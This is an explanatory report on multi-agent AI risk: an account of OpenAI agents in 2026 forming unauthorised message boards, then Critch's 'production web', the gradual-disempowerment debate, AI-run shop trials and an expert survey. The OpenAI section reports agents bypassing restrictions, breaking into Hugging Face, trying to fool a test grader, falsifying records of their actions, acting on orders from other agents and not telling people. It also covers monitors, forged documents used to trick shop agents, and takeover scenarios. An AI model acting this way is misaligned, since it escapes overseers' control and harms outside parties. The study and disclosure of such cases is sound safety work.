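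Robodebt wrongly claimed more than $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis, and the next year it promised to repay $721 million. The program had no more legal authority than Diella, but hundreds of thousands of people had already paid because the demands came from the government and were difficult to challenge.

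## OpenAI's agents and their unauthorised message boards, 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart set up message boards inside the company's research systems. About 1,200 agents used the largest board, and roughly 700 of them took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to set up the boards or take part in the intrusion. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, they communicated against their developer's intention, which makes this the closest real case to the old speculation.

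Most of the evidence comes from two accounts dated 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of it to assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the intrusion. METR warns that these assistants may have made the agents under investigation look better coordinated than they were, and it can't rule out that the assistants lied.

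### From one note to an intrusion

An agent in training left the first message on 12 May. Its task depended on a protein database it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a service that many agents shared, asking for the file in case another agent had it, though it thought a reply unlikely. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own.

OpenAI had several chances to see what was happening. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the shared service fail. OpenAI replaced it two days later,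 which erased the messages. The leaders of the response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day. The main board began late on 8 July. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started.

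During these weeks, agents bypassed their restrictions and entered parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face and other outside parties. The Hugging Face intrusion peaked on 11 and 12 July.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July and linked the intrusion to its agents a day later. Public disclosure followed on 21 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI staff first described the agents' months of cooperation publicly at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to Forlini (2026).

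### Why the agents communicated

In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. Each of its 898 tasks names one flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag.

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

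(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The agents rarely gave up, even after concluding that a task was impossible, and some of those that reasoned longest tried the riskiest things. If an honest "this can't be done" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, any scheme with a small chance of success scores better on average than stopping. OpenAI also found that more complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. Training had reinforced the odd phrasing of Facebook's negotiating bots in the same way.

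OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating came from training too. Some of its training tasks let agents delegate work to one another and exchange messages. The models apparently carried this over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. An agent would often begin by leaving a note for itself, and a second agent would find the note and realise that they could cooperate. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it, because the terms of METR's investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

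OpenAI's account, if right, helps explain why the board came back so soon. Most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that had trained while the first board existed. Replacing the shared service removed the messages but did not change the model.

### How the group organised itself

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the board's chief coordinator for the next two days. It split the search for a way to cheat into projects and assigned parts to other agents. It sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random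 and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, sometimes through intermediaries.

The agents divided the work further among themselves. Some looked for flaws, some for passwords, and some mainly passed on news. They named an "owner" for shared resources and used "hold", "stop" and "veto" to avoid interfering with one another. During the intrusion, one agent asked the rest to hold while it prepared its next step, and others wrote in their reasoning that they should respect the request and wait for its permission.

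One small team of agents had agreed that only one member, which METR calls B, would write to a shared file. The file vanished and B did not answer. A teammate, D, had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and left the file alone.

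Some conventions arose more than once. Two agents, apparently unaware of each other, invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second agent's version spread. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Agents then began signing important messages so that others could check who had written them, and at least 19 had joined the scheme by the end of the day. One of them acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

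Nobody instructed the agents to organise in this way, but their training probably contributed. Language models learn from vast amounts of writing by people who work in teams, and OpenAI had trained these agents to delegate. They were also unusually alike, as about 95 per cent of those in the intrusion were copies of the research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR suggests this similarity may be why agents understood cryptic messages immediately.

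### Goals that passed from agent to agent

Agents often treated assignments on the board as instructions, even though these came from other agents with no authority to give them. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because this would go beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In its reasoning, the first agent took this as authorisation, and it went ahead.

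The same deference led agents to risk their own results. Several projects needed an agent to try something that would probably crash its run, so that the others could learn from the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressed them hard. When one agent tried to delay for two hours, another urged it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds".

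In the theory of collusion, a participant with no future has no reason to keep cooperating, but here the agents nearest their end were among the most willing to help. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose by helping. One wrote that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. Such a sacrifice is weaker evidence of loyalty to the group than one made by an agent that believed it still had something to lose.

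### Refusals, obstruction and a false belief

Some agents found the board and refused to take part. One wrote that the intrusion was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't join. Another decided that a fellow agent's activity was malicious and that it should keep away. According to OpenAI, some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

Objections from within the group could also stop an action. An agent that had gained access to an email account proposed writing to a real researcher for permission to see some data, and asked the others on the board to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. Judging by its name, the second agent had also found the first way into Hugging Face, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's computers.

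METR found that ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. It searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others reasoned that they had nobody to report to, but did not look for a way to report.

The agents also interfered with one another. One complained that another's programs were blocking its queue and had ignored its requests to pause. A second agent found that something had overwritten its work despite a hold. A third gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as agreement. When the agents' virtual computers restarted unexpectedly, several agents confidently predicted when the next restart would happen, and were wrong.

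Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Their largest mistake was to conclude, after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They entered Hugging Face mainly to learn about this grader so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first day, and the intrusion did nothing to raise their scores.

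Sharing notes on the board spared the agents from repeating one another's work, but it also spread this error and made it harder to correct. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the grader was strict, and the successor set hundreds of agents to work on getting round it. If the agents had worked independently, a few might have submitted the flag and moved on.

### Whether people could have followed the messages

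No human took part in the exchanges, and they were only partly legible. Most messages were in compressed English, with words run together and many abbreviations, and METR's investigators found them hard to interpret without the surrounding context. The volume was a bigger obstacle to reading them. METR counted about 63,000 messages, excluding files, and the agents wrote nearly all of them in five days. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 175 hours to read them, or more than four working weeks.

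It is less clear whether the board was secret. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small tests of such falsification. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated grader. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people, and the clearest concerned Hugging Face. The board was not well hidden, since OpenAI's staff came across it in May and again in June, yet it escaped control for two months.

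### How far the agents had a common aim

On 11 July the agents came close to acting as one. Of 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the intrusion began, more than 90 per cent joined it. METR had its AI assistants classify the reasons that 100 agents gave during the busiest hour for joining, and an agent could give several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or reach it | 97 |
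| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain passwords or systems that the group could use | 66 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents had a common aim because OpenAI had given them the same kind of problem, and they did not need to care about the group to work for it.

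The 66 agents in the third row are more worrying. Passwords and control of computers are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that collects them for the group could keep doing so after its original task no longer matters. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were pursuing whatever might make the group more capable. One observed that it and the others had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

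There is little sign, though, that the group could keep itself going. It grew when OpenAI started new batches of agents. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's assistants had identified as the main coordinators of the intrusion. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Activity on the board fell sharply, but some of the organisation survived. A new coordinator appeared on 13 July, and agents that came later found the board and adopted the signing scheme.

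The largest gap in the evidence is the later agents' motive. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers, on OpenAI's own network. Under terms OpenAI had set, METR's investigation ended on 13 July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms ruled out a genuinely independent inquiry. The incident was considerably more serious if the agents wanted control of the cluster for its own sake than if they were still pursuing their earlier, narrow aim of passing ExploitGym.

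### Breaking in is easier than running things

Running a computer network takes a different kind of competence from gaining administrator access to it. A group needs to succeed only once to break in, and failed attempts do it little harm. To run a railway or a payment system, it has to keep nearly everything working at the same time.

Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a system. The chance that at least one succeeds is

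1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9 per cent

Now suppose the 700 agents each run one part of a system that works only if every part does, and each agent gets its part right 99 per cent of the time. The chance that the whole system works is

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent

The second figure is too pessimistic, because real systems have spare parts and can tolerate some errors. The agents' successes also weren't independent, since they built on one another's discoveries. But the comparison shows why a large, error-prone group can be dangerous as an intruder long before it could run a system competently.

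The agents ran a few things for themselves. They maintained shared tools, passed thousands of files to one another, and built an automatic log of when their virtual computers restarted. These lasted for days, and nobody else depended on them. When the agents shared a service with OpenAI's other work, their traffic brought it down. At Hugging Face, one agent found that it could restart or delete working machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but this does not show whether it could have kept them running.

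The agents' access also gave them no authority that people had to accept, whereas a trading program's order binds its owner and pilots must normally obey TCAS. Hugging Face cancelled the agents' access as soon as it knew about them. OpenAI took longer because it didn't know there was any access to cancel.

### The German wiki

Meanwhile, a separate group of agents had been using DseWiki, a German-language website about programming that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this on 4 September 2026, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found the agents' posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity.

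The agents seem to have been doing a timed test in which they looked up facts online. They were supposed to read the web but not write to it. Many had the same questions as earlier agents, so an answer on the wiki could save a later agent a few seconds. Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator began removing them on 2 June, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that pages were disappearing, they made backup copies. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

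There were about 18,000 posts in total. The wiki involved no impossible hacking task, which weakens the idea that ExploitGym alone explains the agents' behaviour. In both episodes, though, the agents were trying to do well on a test and could do better by pooling what they knew.

The researchers identified the agents as OpenAI's from indirect evidence. About half the agents used names that pointed to the company, and OpenAI employees appeared to have visited the site shortly before the posts stopped. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged what it now calls the "wiki incident", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It rejected an outside security researcher's description of the agents' tampering with the site as attempted hacking. People familiar with the matter had told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged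 staff from investigating, which the company denied. OpenAI also said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). The resemblance is a poor reason not to disclose it, because a second board, on a different kind of task, was evidence that the first had not been a fluke.

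Within days, Fortune (2026) reported on more websites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had posted messages and shared data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers searching for others. METR mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, but that it was wrong to blame the AI for doing what people had created it to do.

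### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has put agents in more isolated environments and restricted their access to the internet. It locked away the research model and, as of late August, was holding back its largest planned reward-based training run. It is also changing its training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

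These last two changes address the causes that OpenAI identified, but they may be hard to get right. An agent that stops too readily is less useful, and one that distrusts other agents works poorly in the multi-agent systems that OpenAI sells. The company will have to train its agents to distinguish authorised agents from unauthorised ones, which many of the agents in July did not try to do.

On 16 September, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which introduced rules for disclosing cases of misalignment, together with six reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that two of these resemble the earlier episodes. In one, models used a software repository as a message board, and in the other, cooperating agents shared files on a public website although their task allowed only local files. Under the rules, any employee can ask for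 a case to be made public, but OpenAI decides whether to publish it.

The main safeguard is a set of automatic monitors that read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that system with hindsight, so it may do less well against new kinds of misbehaviour. The monitors also depend on an agent's reasoning to reveal what it is doing. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found the reasoning substantially less revealing in Astra, the model it was releasing that September.

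An alarm also has to lead someone to act, and the one on 27 June did not. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is quick for people, but the agents posted an average of about 200 messages every half-hour in the main board's first three hours.

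## An economy of automated companies: the production web and gradual disempowerment

Hugging Face could shut out the agents that had broken into its systems. An AI system that ran a company would be harder to remove, because its owners would have authorised it to hire, buy and sign contracts, and switching it off would cost them money. Two accounts, from 2021 and 2025, describe how people could willingly hand over a whole economy to machines in this way, one piece at a time.

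### How the production web grows

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described the "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, rival technology companies sell a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find the software can also direct their staff, and they let it. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

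The most automated firms can then deal faster with one another than with anyone else. Suppose two firms take turns making offers and agree on a contract after ten, and that software answers in a minute while a human manager takes a day. Two automated firms finish in ten minutes, but if a human manager negotiates for one side, it takes about five days. An automated firm that needs to act quickly will therefore look for automated suppliers and customers.

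In Critch's story, these firms form a network that spans materials, property, construction and utilities, and includes factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they come to make everything they need without relying on companies outside the network. One firm develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

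At first people live well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. This makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since competition law in the story looks mainly at whether consumers are worse off. The companies also pay one another in digital currencies instead of waiting for banks, which leaves auditors without the usual records. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' plants are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. Production gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

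Critch wrote several versions of the story to show that the outcome depends little on the details. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then either follow or lose influence.

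Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Competition makes the production web robust because if a government closed one automated company, a competitor would probably take over its customers.

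### Would the companies still pay their owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the story in an exchange with Critch. He accepted that competition would push companies to automate and invest heavily, but he couldn't see why their owners would stop benefiting. He argued that a company loyal to its shareholders could trade as fast and produce as much as one that wasn't, and then pay them the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the shareholders would want more of it, and a loyal company would work to supply it.

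Christiano also asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't warn the board about where things were heading, since the outcome would be a disaster for the owners too. In his view, a system that keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard case of misalignment.

Critch replied that the directors would have given up these conversations themselves. At first, the automated chief executive checks in with them regularly, and their comments keep its decisions close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to check in less often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will suit them less well, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes all the others would slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle to an agreement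 between the boards.

The strength of this reply depends on how much growth a company gives up by keeping people involved. Suppose the whole economy grows by a factor of *G*, and one company grows at a fraction *f* of the average rate. Its share of the economy is then multiplied by

*G*^(*f* − 1)

In an example of Christiano's, the economy grows 10,000-fold. The average owner reinvests 99 per cent of income, while a more generous one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, *f* is 95/99, or about 0.96, and the generous owner keeps about 69 per cent of the original share. Christiano's rough estimate was half. Either loss is small over such a long period of growth. But if waiting for human approval halved a company's growth rate, *f* would be 0.5 and the company would keep only 1 per cent of its original share.

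Paying a dividend takes almost no time, so Christiano has the better argument about money. But directors who want to follow and approve decisions need time that their competitors may not take, which makes Critch more convincing about understanding. Directors could plausibly end up rich and ignorant of what their companies do, but it is much less plausible that they would suffocate. Long before that, shortages of water or farmland would affect prices and the directors' own lives, and a loyal system could follow a simple instruction to prevent them. The story could end in extinction only if the companies' AI failed its owners badly or the owners lost the power to change its instructions.

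Critch thinks that this sharp line between loyal and disloyal systems is itself unsafe, because loyalty comes in degrees. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. This comparison assumes that each small error builds on the last and nobody corrects any of them, so it overstates the danger if owners notice and fix some of the errors.

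The two also disagreed about whether the companies would combine. Critch expected the most productive parts of rival societies to cooperate so well that they would overwhelm the societies that built them. Christiano asked for an example, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one for free would lose money and fall behind. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but that is ordinary trade and doesn't require a common aim. The production web may not require one either, because if each company sells mostly to other automated companies, all of them can neglect human customers without agreeing to do so.

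Another participant argued that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China make up much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies for far less serious reasons than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, they would hear about the danger, and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. Critch was less confident. He personally estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more societies would each loosen their control over technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over the world. He said both estimates were lower than they would have been three years earlier.

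### Why governments and companies need people

Critch's story is mainly about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. It argues that people influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting products, but also because economies and states have always needed human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

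In the economy, people exert this influence through wages. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because they have wages to spend and farmers, shippers and baristas earn theirs by supplying it. If AI did the work, less money would reach households and companies would have less reason to make what households want. Strikes would also lose their force, since an employer could replace the strikers with software.

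Wages might give little warning of this. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. Meanwhile, people have less reason to train for jobs that machines may soon do, which makes these people easier to replace.

A state depends on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that impoverishes its workers loses revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. AI could weaken both restraints by generating the revenue itself and by taking over much of the work of the police and army. It could also help a government predict protests and stop them early. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might be unable to follow them without help from AI.

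Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε* × (1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, and *ε* reflects how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. With an illustrative *ε* of 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent of GDP if capital receives 40 per cent of income, but falls below 10 per cent if capital receives 90 per cent. The government then has to find most of its money elsewhere.

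The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted ruinous ideas tended to fail, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to one another could keep a harmful idea in circulation even if it ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy government could repair a failing economy, because each remedy relies more heavily on another part of the system. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them for revenue. The companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

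The result could be mild or severe, and neither form requires any AI system to plot against people. In the mild form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than today, but have little effect on what the economy produces or what the state does. In the severe form, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

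### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with today's rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. These governments need less from their citizens, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Citizens who pay little or no tax tend to take less part in politics.

Irwin and colleagues repeat the comparison but overstate it, saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs and services, and most of their citizens are far from destitute. Those citizens have little say in who governs them, so the two countries illustrate the mild form of disempowerment better than the severe one.

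Norway is a difficult case for the theory. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, it went on taxing its citizens, and its government still answers to them. The order of events may therefore matter, and countries that already have strong institutions might keep them even if most of their revenue came from AI.

The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one way, because even an oil state needs people to staff its army, police and ministries, and a highly automated state might not. But it also gives Kulveit and colleagues less support than they need. Particular people, such as a royal family or party leaders, control the oil money, so oil states show how most people could lose influence, but not how everyone could.

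### Ownership, taxes and the few people left in charge

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

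Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the surplus. People who own shares could have AI invest for them and so keep up with economic growth without working.

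In the discussion that followed, the paper's authors replied that this makes everything depend on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing. One author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson answered that such rules would favour people allowed to invest, which again leads to concentration among humans.

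The authors also distinguished owning something from controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how it raises money or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British monarchs did not lose their power quietly: Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. The example therefore supports the claim that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it gives little reason to expect that owners wouldn't notice the loss.

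Davidson suggests that the government give everyone some of the money from taxes on AI and legally require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income from capital that didn't depend on the government approving the money again each year. A later government could still change the law, but taking away property that every voter owned would probably be harder than cutting a benefit.

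Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a percentage surcharge on the use of AI models. Providers already bill by the token, a piece of text that a model processes, so the tax would be added to the existing bill. It would apply where people use the AI instead of where the company has its servers, so countries without an AI industry would also receive revenue.

The tax could keep a government solvent after wages had shrunk, but it would not by itself make the government responsive to its citizens, since revenue from AI could have the same political effect as revenue from oil. The tax also exempts sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. In a production web, where companies trade mostly with one another, this would exempt much of the economy.

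People disagree about misalignment partly because they use the word differently. The authors say their argument holds even if each AI system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts tolerably well. They agree that it would fail if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. A system could be aligned in the first sense and still help a company lobby against the public interest.

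Davidson asks how the few people who run leading governments and AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI advisers. The advisers would warn them of what was coming, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. One author replied that leaders today regularly listen to bad advisers. Another suggested that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI do as it pleases.

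Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this opposing argument, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling models that give unwelcome warnings. He still thinks people would have strong reasons to want the truth. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether companies will keep offering honest advice when it reduces their sales, which researchers can test on today's models.

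### Resistance and differences between countries

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. The many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse. Jedlička argues that people would also interpret what was happening, organise and push back, which could slow or reverse the process. The English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

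These examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise. But they could face opposition from the many people whose jobs and investments depend on AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-assisted surveillance and policing could stop a revolt before it became effective. That would be true only late in the process, because people can withhold their labour while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Their bargaining power is therefore greatest early on, when the harm is hardest to see. Davidson argues that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, but the extra time would help them less if they were losing the means to act.

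What people expect of AI could change the course of events before the technology does. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expected AI to make them powerless might likewise strike, riot or elect a government that banned it. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden social change caused by the expected arrival of very advanced AI.

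Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest it could be, pointing to the European Union's stronger protections for workers than those in the United States and the Chinese Communist Party's tight control over companies. In Critch's version with competing countries, however, strict countries relax their rules once lenient ones outgrow them. The formula for a company's share, applied to countries, implies that a strict country would keep most of its influence for a long time only if the difference in growth were small.

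### Shops and markets run by AI agents

Both accounts assume that AI will be able to run companies well. Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing this in 2025 with Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers, while people filled the shelves. Claudius lost money in the first trial, which lasted about a month. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to customers who asked, and did not accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15.

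By December 2025, newer models and better tools had largely ended the losses, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive, but it was a poor supervisor, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Simple procedures helped more, such as requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

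The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, where reporters used forged board documents to persuade the agents that the chief executive had lost its authority, and then got goods for free. People easily took back control from the machines in this case, but a thief could have used the same trick. Fixing the weakness would also make the agents harder for outsiders to overrule.

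In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which recruited human staff. Critch's story also begins with software that directs employees, but Andon Labs remained responsible for its shop. These trials show that agents can now do much of a shop manager's job. People still provided the premises, the money and the physical work, so the trials don't show that automated companies could supply one another without them.

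Markets in which agents deal with each other are more relevant to the production web. Microsoft researchers built one in 2025, called Magentic Marketplace, and ran experiments with 100 agents buying for customers and 300 selling for businesses such as restaurants. All the models they tested tended to accept the first offer, so answering quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A business whose offers had to wait for a manager's approval would have done badly. This supports Critch's claim that competition would push people out of decisions, although designers could remove much of the pressure by making buyers wait and compare offers.

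Anthropic tried a market with real goods in Project Deal (2026), in which Claude agents bargained over the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals. In comparison runs, people represented by a weaker model tended to get worse prices but did not seem to notice. This is a problem for Davidson's idea that people could keep their wealth by having AI invest for them. Those who could afford only weaker agents might lose a little on every transaction without knowing why, even if their agents were perfectly loyal.

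### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risks such as conflict, collusion and failures that spread from agent to agent. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

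For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. Multi-agent risks were not among the five they rated most severe.

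The experts also estimated the risks in a future with practical, cost-effective safety measures. On average, they still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and they gave five of them more than 10 per cent. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so the panel's average for them must have been between 5 and 10 per cent.

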